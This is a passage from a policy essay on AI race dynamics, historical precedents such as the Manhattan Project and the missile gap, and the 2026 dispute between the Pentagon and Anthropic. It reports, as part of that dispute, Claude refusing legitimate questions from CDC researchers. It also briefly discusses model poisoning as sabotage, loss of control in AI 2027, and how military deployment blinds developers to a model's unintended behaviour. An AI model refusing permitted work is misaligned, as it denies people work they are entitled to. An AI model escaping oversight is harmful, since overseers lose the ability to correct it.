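The main objection is that this kind of deterrence requires a clear view of the rival's work and a reliable way to damage it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that stability depends on both sides having both. It describes sabotage that escalates from cyberattacks and model poisoning to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. Its precedents include the cyberattacks by the United States and Israel on Iran's nuclear programme, and the Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear programme in the Second World War. None of them took place between great powers at peace. In *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks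 on DeepCent fail because China has isolated its data centres, which would leave the United States to choose between bombing them and doing nothing.

A government that wrongly thinks its rival is close to superintelligence has a reason to attack, so exaggerated claims about a rival's progress could start a war as well as a race. Katzke and Futerman warn that a government might be tempted to launch a limited strike on data centres because it expects to keep the conflict small. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

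### What happened in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew all his competitors would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer that, but an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange.

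In September Amodei publicly called for slower development of AI capabilities, to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him. Lab staff also signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some of their training that year, after incidents involving their models. But Trump refused to slow AI development.

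The executives' statements are weak evidence about whether they face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. Competitors in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer a general pause to a general race, and each would still race if the others stopped. To show that they face a trust dilemma, the executives would have to slow down when they knew their rivals had. They risk little by speaking in favour of a pause as long as nobody expects one. Fudenberg and Koh also note critics' warning that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in front. A leading company might support a slower pace for that reason even if it did not fear its own models.

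The pauses in training are stronger evidence, because they delayed the companies' work. Each company stopped some work without an agreement that its competitors would do the same, so the pressure to race did not override every other concern. But a company that stops part of its training to repair a fault may be protecting its product or its legal position, and it may expect to catch up later. The pauses therefore do not show that a lab would give up its lead for safety.

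*AI 2027* is set later and under greater pressure. When the Oversight Committee votes in October 2027, OpenBrain's AI is doing a year's worth of algorithmic research every week, so a month's pause would sacrifice far more progress than it would have in 2026. Nobody has yet faced that choice. One difference from the race ending is that OpenBrain's leaders argue against a pause, whereas in 2026 the heads of several real companies asked for a slower pace, and two of the companies stopped some work on their own. Their conduct is closer to the slowdown ending, except that the committee in that ending includes government officials.

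The real president resembles the fictional one more closely. In the race ending, the fictional president turns down Beijing's offer of a pause. He acts as if he would rather race while China holds back than have both countries hold back, so Chinese assurances cannot change his mind. In the slowdown ending, a proposal for a mutual slowdown fails because neither government trusts the other, but the two later make a deal enforced by an AI they design together.

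Trump may have refused because he thinks the danger of losing control of AI is small, or because he thinks China would carry on if America stopped. Someone who wanted to change his policy would need to know which, because better inspections would help only if he doubts China. If he is not worried about AI, only evidence of the danger could persuade him. The companies' pauses cannot settle this, since they show how firms treat their own models and not how a president would treat a rival state. A clearer test would be whether America kept racing after its inspectors had confirmed a Chinese pause, since mistrust of China could not then be the reason.

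## What earlier arms races and state takeovers of industry show

In 1944, the United States discovered that Germany had no atomic bomb and had dropped out of the race to build one. People on both sides of the argument about AI cite that period and the Cold War. How each case bears on the argument depends on what officials believed, what was true and what the state then did.

### The race against a German bomb

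German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, and physicists who had fled Hitler feared he would get a bomb first. Their letter of warning, which Leo Szilard helped to draft and Albert Einstein signed, reached President Roosevelt in October 1939. He appointed a committee with a first budget of $6,000 for experiments. Work moved slowly for almost two years, largely because nobody could show that a bomb would be light enough for an aircraft or ready before the war ended. In 1940 two refugees in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, estimated that about a kilogram of the rare isotope uranium-235 might be enough for a bomb. The figure was too low, but it led to a British report in 1941 that a bomb was feasible and could be ready by the end of 1943. That report did far more than Einstein's letter to persuade the US government to act.

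This history partly supports Aschenbrenner. Officials did commit enormous sums, but only once an engineering estimate had convinced them, two years after the alarm and shortly before the country entered a world war.

Germany had started research on an atomic bomb in 1939. In early 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb could not affect the war and gave up control of the project. The physicists went on with small reactor experiments but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago managed in December 1942. Germany had therefore largely dropped out by the time the US Army took over the American programme in the summer of 1942. The Americans learned this only in November 1944, when an intelligence team read captured papers in Strasbourg.

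The Manhattan Project did not slow down when the German threat faded. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos because his reason for joining no longer existed, but almost everyone else stayed. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The United States was still fighting Japan, and planners had discussed the Japanese fleet as a first target as early as May 1943. Officials had also spent close to $2 billion that they would have to justify to Congress, and some of them expected the bomb to give them leverage over the Soviet Union. Fear of Germany therefore explains why the project started better than why it was completed. Critics of a national AI project can fairly cite it as a programme that outlived its first purpose, although the example is imperfect because there was a second enemy.

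The project's secrecy is also relevant to Aschenbrenner's plan to lock down the labs and use the resulting lead for safety. Sophia Hatz's review of 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology includes the philosopher Toby Ord's study of Soviet spying on Los Alamos. According to Hatz, Ord concludes that even with security as tight as that at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. Anyone who left the safety work until just before the breakthrough would then have little time to do it.

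### Bombers and missiles that were not there

In July 1955 the Soviet Union flew its new jet bombers over Moscow, reportedly sending the same aircraft around to fly past again. American analysts projected in 1956 that the Soviets could have up to 800 long-range bombers by about 1960, and Congress voted roughly $900 million more than the Air Force had requested. U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union that summer and found far fewer bombers than expected, and in 1960 the actual number was below 200.

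The missile gap followed the same course, with larger errors. After the launch of Sputnik in October 1957, official estimates suggested that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles in the early 1960s. According to an internal CIA history (1975), worry in the White House and Congress led the agency to schedule three major estimates for late 1959. These gave a realistic date for the first operational missiles and began to count launchers, which matter more than the total number of missiles. Political alarm improved the intelligence, but John F. Kennedy still campaigned on the gap in 1960.

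According to the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*, the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and his deputy examined satellite photographs themselves in January 1961 and found no Soviet launchers, which were large enough to be easy to spot. By September the official estimate was no more than 25 Soviet missiles. That estimate, the US State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), also records 39 launch operations at the main Soviet test range since January, with more failures than in any earlier period. The Soviet programme was real, but the Americans had overestimated its size. A later estimate in the State Department's records says that the Soviets deployed four launchers for their first type of missile.

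Kennedy's administration went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles although it knew that America was ahead. This looks like "suboptimal arming", the political scientist Charles Glaser's term for a build-up that fits a state's security situation badly. *Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) adopts the term.

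It is less clear that bad estimates were to blame. A talking paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that the estimates of 1957 to 1960 contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, though the agency had an obvious interest in saying so. But an official quoted in the same file admitted at the time that nobody knew precisely how many missiles the Soviet Union had, so politicians who spoke with certainty were going beyond the intelligence. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the forecasts "reasonable, although erroneous".

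The American build-up that followed the false missile gap may not have caused the Soviet one. By mid-1964, American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have 205 to 235 launchers, but nearly all of these were for second-generation missiles, and the Soviet Union was already testing the main one in 1960, before Kennedy took office. An article in War on the Rocks points to three Cold War studies prompted by concern that the "action-reaction" model, in which each side builds in response to the other, had seriously misled American arms policy. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in 1974 that American officials overestimated Soviet missiles in the late 1950s, then underestimated them for much of the 1960s. Someone who discounted every warning of a Soviet build-up because the missile gap had been false would have been wrong within a few years.

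Satellite photographs could end the controversy over the missile gap because the disputed missiles were huge, fixed and outdoors. Large data centres are too, so photographs could also refute a claim that China had twice as many as it did. But a false belief that China is ahead in AI could last longer than the missile gap did, because photographs could not refute a claim that a Chinese lab had found a better algorithm.

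### Why international control of the atom failed

For a short time after Hiroshima, governments seriously considered avoiding a nuclear arms race. In March 1946, an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority should own the raw materials and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. Bernard Baruch, an American official, presented a modified plan to the United Nations that June. He opened by describing the task as a choice "between the quick and the dead", words that Lewis-Jones uses as an epigraph in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*. In securitization terms, Baruch was naming humanity as the thing to be saved.

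The terms of the plan were less even-handed. Baruch wanted no member to be able to veto punishments for violators, and the United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy the bombs first. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American proposal by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet cooperation.

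American officials also misjudged how long their monopoly would last. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to build a bomb. Stalin ordered a crash programme in August 1945, his spies supplied plans of the American weapon, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

Historians disagree about why the plan failed. In Hatz's summary, Zaidi and Dafoe blame the growing Cold War, reluctance to give up sovereignty, excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington. Boudreaux and colleagues say that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) gives more weight to what the leaders believed. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, by the same author, says that Truman was only half persuaded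 that the bomb required such measures, and that Stalin seems never to have considered them. If Stalin was never open to the idea, a fairer plan would have failed too.

Aschenbrenner's plan to secure America's lead before offering China a deal has the same structure as Baruch's. Baruch made his offer when only America had the bomb, and the Soviet Union chose to build its own. Aschenbrenner could answer that superintelligence would let America enforce its terms, which a few early atomic bombs could not do. If it would not, the case suggests making a deal before anyone has the technology, when both sides would give up the same thing.

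Agreement came later with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which Boudreaux and colleagues argue became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in keeping the bomb from everyone else. Rivals have also cooperated on narrower problems. Jeffrey Ding, whose work on nuclear safety Hatz also reviews, finds that sharing complex safety technology requires close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

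### How the American state has taken over industry

None of the weapons races led the US government to take over an existing industry to get ahead of a rival. When it took control of private firms, it was usually to keep their operations running. Atomic energy is the exception, but the government had built that industry itself.

| Case | Why the state stepped in | What it controlled | How control ended |
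|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1917–20 | Wartime traffic had jammed the lines to the eastern ports | Operation of most of the network, while the owners kept their property and received compensation | Congress returned the lines |
| War production, 1942–45 | The armed forces needed far more than industry was making | Materials, priorities and many new factories | The war ended and the government sold off plants |
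| Steel mills, 1952 | A strike threatened supplies for the Korean War | Formal possession for less than two months | The Supreme Court ruled against the president |
| Atomic energy, from 1946 | Congress wanted the bomb kept secret and under civilian control | All fissile material and the plants that made it | Congress let private firms own reactors from 1954 |

The railways are the clearest case of a president taking over a whole working industry. Woodrow Wilson used a 1916 law to do it. The existing managers mostly kept running the lines. The unions wanted the government to keep the railways after the war, but Congress refused, even though the state had run them for two years.

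In the Second World War the government directed far more of the economy but took over much less of it. The War Production Board stopped civilian car production in 1942 and decided who received scarce metals. The government paid for new factories and had private companies run them. It did seize dozens of plants, mostly because of labour disputes. Even the Manhattan Project depended on companies. DuPont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and other firms ran the uranium plants.

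Truman's seizure of the steel mills shows the legal limits on state takeovers of industry. On 8 April 1952, hours before a strike, he told his commerce secretary to take possession of the mills because he thought a stoppage would endanger American troops in Korea. The companies went to court that night. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress allowed the seizure. The workers then struck for 53 days while the war continued.

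The ruling does not forbid nationalization. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion that the president's power is greatest when he acts with the approval of Congress and weakest when he acts against its will. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents a general power to seize plants in labour disputes and rejected the idea. A president who wanted to take over a frontier lab would need either a law that supported him or owners who did not sue. *AI 2027* assumes that the owners do not sue when its fictional president consolidates the American labs.

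The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went furthest in putting an industry under state control. It created a civilian commission that owned the fissionable materials and the plants that produced them, and it treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it existed. Private companies still operated the plants under contract, but they could not own the material they produced.

### Which precedent fits a frontier lab

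Among the precedents, atomic energy is the closest to AI in the danger of what it makes, but it differs in ownership. The state had paid for the atomic industry from the beginning and had no shareholders to buy out, whereas private investors own the frontier labs and millions of customers use their products. Hatz finds that researchers consistently describe the comparison as limited, partly because the state controlled nuclear work early on while private industry dominates AI.

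The railways were private and had customers, but the government could run them with the same trains and crews because their value lay in physical assets. Much of a lab's value lies in a few hundred researchers who can resign. Steel is a weak comparison for the same reason, and is relevant mainly to the legal question.

Wartime contractors seem the closest precedent for government control of an AI lab. They kept their owners and managers while the state decided what they made and who received it, which is soft nationalization. DuPont is an especially good match because its plutonium work was secret and dangerous, and the government could not do it alone. But DuPont had no commercial plutonium business to protect and wanted to leave the work after the war. A frontier lab's most dangerous model may also be its best product, so its managers would have much more reason to resist government control.

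These cases cannot supply a reliable base rate, meaning the share of similar cases in which the state took control. They are famous because the state intervened, and there is no agreed list of technologies it might have taken over but did not. The rate therefore depends on which technologies are counted. One study that Hatz reviews compares American policy on nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology. Only nuclear technology became a state monopoly, which gives a rate of one in four. Adding semiconductors would make it one in five, and dropping biotechnology instead would make it one in three.

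The record does support some weaker expectations. Three of the four interventions in the table began during a war, and the fourth concerned a weapon that a war had produced. None was a peacetime seizure of a private technology company to secure a lead over a rival. When the state needed private expertise, it normally left companies in place and controlled them through contracts and priorities, and its control of firms it had not created was temporary. This pattern fits the Boeing or Lockheed Martin version of The Project much better than it fits literal nationalization. It also suggests that even the soft control Aschenbrenner predicts would be unusual without a war or a shock of similar size.

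### Sears's study of threats to humanity

Nathan Sears, the Canadian scholar on whom Futerman relies, made the most systematic attempt to explain when macrosecuritization (framing a danger as a threat to all of humanity) succeeds or fails. His dissertation abstract, reproduced in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, describes detailed studies of the control of atomic energy (1942–46), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–72) and AI (from 2014).

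He also surveyed a wider set of ten cases. He counted a case as a failure if someone with standing to speak on the issue had called it a threat to humanity and proposed a solution, but states did not respond strongly enough to reduce the danger.

| At least partial success | Failure |
|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | International control of atomic energy |
| Biological weapons | Prohibition of nuclear weapons |
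| Nuclear winter | Global warming |
| The ozone hole | The climate emergency |
| | Loss of biodiversity |
| | Artificial intelligence |

In each failure, Sears argues, a story about protecting the nation prevailed over one about protecting humanity, and leaders came to fear the rival more than the shared danger. Which story prevails depends on how stable the balance of power is, how strong the domestic groups promoting each story are, and what leaders believe about the threat. All three conditions worked against Baruch in 1946. Power was shifting, American scientists who wanted international control had lost influence to the military, and Stalin's main fear was the American bomb.

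The coding is open to dispute. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, given that the Soviet Union signed it and then launched the largest biological weapons programme in history. He also asks why the list omits the control of anti-ballistic missiles, which he considers an excellent example of great-power cooperation. Counting the convention as a failure would leave three successes out of ten, while adding anti-ballistic missile control to the original list as a success would make five out of eleven.

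The ten cases also overlap, since four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate, so they provide far fewer than ten independent tests. The coding may also be circular, because a researcher who knows that cooperation failed may be quicker to find that the national story was dominant. AI was still an unfinished case when Sears coded it. According to *Remembering the scholarship of Nathan Sears* (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023), he defended the dissertation in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He died the following March, before he could turn it into a book or answer his critics.

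Another objection concerns the remedy. In the subtitle of *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask whether Sears's earlier framework would safeguard humanity or globalize power. A government can justify emergency measures by claiming to act for humanity, and somebody has to decide who speaks for everyone. Sears acknowledged part of this problem in a conversation that Belfield recalls, saying that his own work had been guilty of "papering-over difference" between communities.

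Critics use Sears's finding against Aschenbrenner's recommendation, but it also supports Aschenbrenner's prediction. If great powers usually come to treat dangerous technologies as contests between nations, it is reasonable to expect the same with AI. Critics can consistently hold that this outcome is both likely and bad. But the more reliable the pattern is, the less any single essay can be responsible for it, which weakens the charge that Aschenbrenner is creating the race. Sears's work also provides little evidence about who will own the labs, because a state can treat climate change or a rival's missiles as a national contest without nationalizing anything.

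*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* gives another reason why a bad start is hard to undo. When a technology is new, people disagree about how dangerous it is, and by the time they agree, institutions have formed around it. Nuclear weapons also seem to make major wars rarer but an eventual one much worse, and each generation tolerates this because the disaster will probably fall on a later one. In the summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, the author is cautious about extending this argument to AI. If superintelligence is a danger to get through once, after which an aligned system would keep everyone safe, as many people think, then a permanent nuclear standoff is a poor comparison. The author doubts that alignment will be that simple, since it may be a long process and may not stay solved.

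### A technology without a finish line

The atomic bomb is also a limited precedent for AI, because a bomb either explodes or doesn't, while AI, as Arbel and Tokson object, has no finish line. AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, with uses across the economy. Hatz finds that scholars mostly refuse to call AI competition as a whole an arms race for this reason, though they accept that one could develop in military applications. Some prefer to compare it to the space race, which was driven as much by prestige as by security.

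Ding makes the most detailed version of this objection in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that countries gain lasting power from general-purpose technologies more by spreading them widely than by inventing them first or dominating the newest industries. In the late nineteenth century the United States overtook Britain partly because it trained many ordinary engineers who could apply new machinery across industries. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy. It did not, which Ding attributes partly to computing spreading more slowly through the rest of Japanese industry.

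This process takes decades. The first commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electricity raised American factory productivity sharply only in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings around electric motors. On this view, a two-month lead in AI research matters very little. A national project that confined the best models to a secure site might reduce American power by keeping them from the businesses that would use them. Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954 partly because a state monopoly was a poor way to develop a civilian industry.

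The best reply is that no earlier general-purpose technology could improve itself. Electricity spread slowly because people had to learn to use it, retrain workers and rebuild factories. An AI that does AI research has its first important use inside the lab that made it, so its effects can build up before any other business uses it. A sufficiently capable system might also do much of the redesigning and retraining that took 40 years with electricity. Some military uses, such as hacking an enemy's command network, need only one data centre and a good model, so they don't depend on wide adoption.

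Even if the reply is right, some delay remains, because factories and armies still have to catch up with the research. Katzke and Futerman's point that a sudden jump is harder to control also applies. *Superintelligence Strategy* likewise discusses self-improving AI, which it calls "intelligence recursion", in its section on loss of control, which is separate from its section on strategic competition.

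If Ding is right about AI, a government that wants national power should leave companies free to sell their models and should focus on training people to use them. But if AI systems doing AI research produce a sudden jump in capability, the atomic precedent becomes more relevant, because the most valuable and dangerous system would exist in one place before anyone outside had used it.

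## What the Pentagon has obtained from frontier labs

The US military now has contracts with frontier labs, as it did with DuPont in the Second World War, but it has mostly bought access to models the labs had already built for other customers. There is no public evidence that it decides what a lab trains next. The takeover scenarios depend on officials having that power, or at least the power to decide whether a lab keeps using its newest model.

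### What the military bought in 2025

In February 2025 Google dropped a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It had made the promise in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google executives explained the change partly by citing a global competition for AI leadership, which they thought democracies should win. The change made Google a willing supplier to the Pentagon, but it gave the Pentagon no authority over the company, which could still turn down any contract.

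The military's other arrangements that year gave it more:

| Arrangement | What the military got | Intended use | Who kept control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov, from March | A version of Anthropic's Claude for national security users | Intelligence analysis and other sensitive work | The Pentagon ran the model, while Anthropic trained it and limited its use by contract |
| Detachment 201, June | Part-time advice from four technology executives, whom the Army made reserve officers | Modernizing the Army | The Army commands the officers, not their companies |
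| Awards of up to $200 million each, June and July | Work by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Prototypes and AI agents for combat and office tasks | The Pentagon chose the projects, and the labs kept their models and research |
| GenAI.mil, December | A chatbot platform that started with Google's Gemini | Unclassified staff work | The Pentagon chose which companies' models to admit |

The awards, each capped at $200 million, were small for most of the companies. Anthropic's ran for two years, so it came to at most $100 million a year, about 2 percent of the company's revenue, which had reached $5 billion a year by August 2025. OpenAI's ran for about one year and could also reach about 2 percent of its revenue, then about $10 billion a year. Google's parent company took in $350 billion in 2024. The award could have been a large part of the business only for xAI, which reportedly expected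 about $500 million in revenue in 2025. The Pentagon committed just under $2 million when it signed with OpenAI. Threatening to withdraw sums like these would give the Pentagon little influence over most labs' research.

The Army's Detachment 201 included Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, Bob McGrew, its former research chief, and executives from Meta and Palantir. They can help the Army understand what to buy, but the Army cannot give OpenAI orders through them. Critics worried that they would also help their employers sell to the Army.

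The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the best public account of how a lab's model works inside the military. In it, Judge Rita Lin sets out facts that neither side disputed. Anthropic gives a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its contractors. The Pentagon and the cloud companies test it with prompts that imitate real tasks before they approve it. After that, Anthropic cannot see users' prompts, change the model or switch it off. A safeguard scores prompts for risk, but it cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy's limits.

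This arrangement protects military secrets, but it also removes a check on the model. If Claude Gov began to behave in unintended ways, its developers, who know most about how it was trained, would not see the evidence, and the military would have to notice the problem itself.

### Two limits and an ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

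Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. He defended the limit on weapons by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how serious a mistake could be. Better models might remove the objection on weapons but not the one on surveillance.

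The Pentagon said it had no plans for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, saying that such surveillance is illegal and that the department did not want such weapons. If so, the two sides were arguing mainly about who would decide how the military could use AI. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Thayer defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He argues that commanders can't be sure what they can rely on if a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

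According to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the military could call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic seems to have meant this to offer flexibility, but Michael later described it as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

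On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or might use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make it provide Claude without the limits.

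Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic.

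### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The DPA's strongest power lets the government place "rated" orders, which a company must generally accept and fill before those of its other customers. The government can also allocate materials, services and facilities. The "DX" rating that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wanted for AI suppliers is the highest priority an order can have. Other parts of the act let the government lend to companies, promise to buy what they make and demand information from them. The Biden administration used the power to demand information in 2023 to make developers report on their largest training runs.

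The Defense Production Act is better suited to factories than to AI labs. Under Commerce Department rules, a supplier may reject a rated order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. If the Pentagon had placed a rated order for Claude Gov without limits on its use, Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were regular terms, since they had always applied to the Pentagon's use of Claude. The Pentagon could have replied that terms of sale cover matters such as price and payment, and that it was ordering the model it already had. Because the limits existed only in the contract, Anthropic would not have had to change the model. It is unclear who would have won.

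An order to retrain Claude to do tasks it had learned to refuse would have been harder to defend, because it would have amounted to an order for a new product. The act also gives the government no power to dismiss a lab's managers or stop its researchers from resigning. The original version let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. Someone who wilfully disobeys the current act faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but the prison term might worry its executives.

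A president could therefore use the DPA to give the Pentagon priority over other customers for a lab's existing model, and perhaps for some of its computing power. He could control how a scarce material is distributed in the civilian market only after finding that it was essential to national defence and that the military could not otherwise meet its needs. The transfer of computing power to OpenBrain in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* would require a very broad reading of these powers. The act would not let a president put officials in charge of a lab's research, which the strongest form of The Project would involve.

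### One dispute, two rulings

Hegseth did not use the DPA. On 3 March he designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws that let the Pentagon exclude suppliers whose products might compromise its systems. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, which reached opposite results from largely the same facts.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
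|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Must the supplier be hostile? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Status in late November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force |

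Judge Lin found that the Pentagon's stated reasons for the designation were a pretext. Michael wrote the four-page memo supporting it one business day after Hegseth had announced it. In the memo, he called Anthropic a "hostile party" that might disable Claude during a war. Two days later he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In court, the government stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use and argued instead that a future version might be sabotaged.

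Lin also thought the DPA threat undermined the designation, because a company cannot be both essential to national security and a threat to it. The DPA threat is persuasive evidence that nobody really expected sabotage. But a supplier can be both indispensable and unreliable, and the Pentagon had let itself depend on a single model whose maker could refuse to sell it the next one.

The appeals court was more deferential. In April it declined to suspend the designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court was reluctant to manage how the department obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", a reference to the war with Iran. In September the majority decided that a supplier can be a risk without being malicious. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that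 the majority concluded that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company did nothing to the model after delivery.

Part of the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin had considered the same incident and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought this law required malicious intent too.

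The majority's reasoning could apply to any frontier lab, since all of them train their models to refuse some requests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) whether a logistics company that would not send staff into a war zone without protection could also be a supply-chain risk. If the ruling stands, officials will be able to influence how labs train their models by threatening to exclude those whose models refuse too much. The threat would work only on labs that wanted defence business or had customers who did.

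In his memo, Michael described Claude as a "black box" that might contain hidden biases. People who worry about misaligned AI say much the same, but Michael was worried about the company's intentions rather than the model's. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so replacing it with a competitor's model did not reduce the risk of misalignment.

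On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. As of 20 November the court had not decided. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that forecast, and courts usually reject such petitions.

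### New suppliers and an old one

On the day of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The company later published the limits in its defence contracts, which rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The first two sound almost identical to the limits Anthropic had refused to drop.

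One explanation is that the two companies' terms differ in substance. If a contract forbids only what the law already forbids, the Pentagon gives up nothing by signing it. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", although he was criticizing a competitor that had just replaced Anthropic. OpenAI has also said that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", which suggests that it accepted the government's final say. Lin's explanation is that officials were punishing Anthropic for criticizing them in public. The appeals court rejected this, and comparing the two companies' full contract terms would be the best way to test it.

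Removing Claude took longer than the six months Trump had allowed, which ended on 27 August. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that two weeks later, Michael estimated that about 90 percent of the work on classified systems had moved to other models. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project that Google's staff had protested against, had switched months earlier. Its users now had newer OpenAI models and xAI's Grok. Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading company can change from month to month.

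Meanwhile, other officials wanted more from Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, a model it offered to selected organizations for finding and repairing software flaws. White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun to use the model. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so if the reports are right, it was adopting Anthropic's newest model while another part of the department was removing the company's older ones. The NSA also runs voluntary tests of models under an executive order of June 2026.

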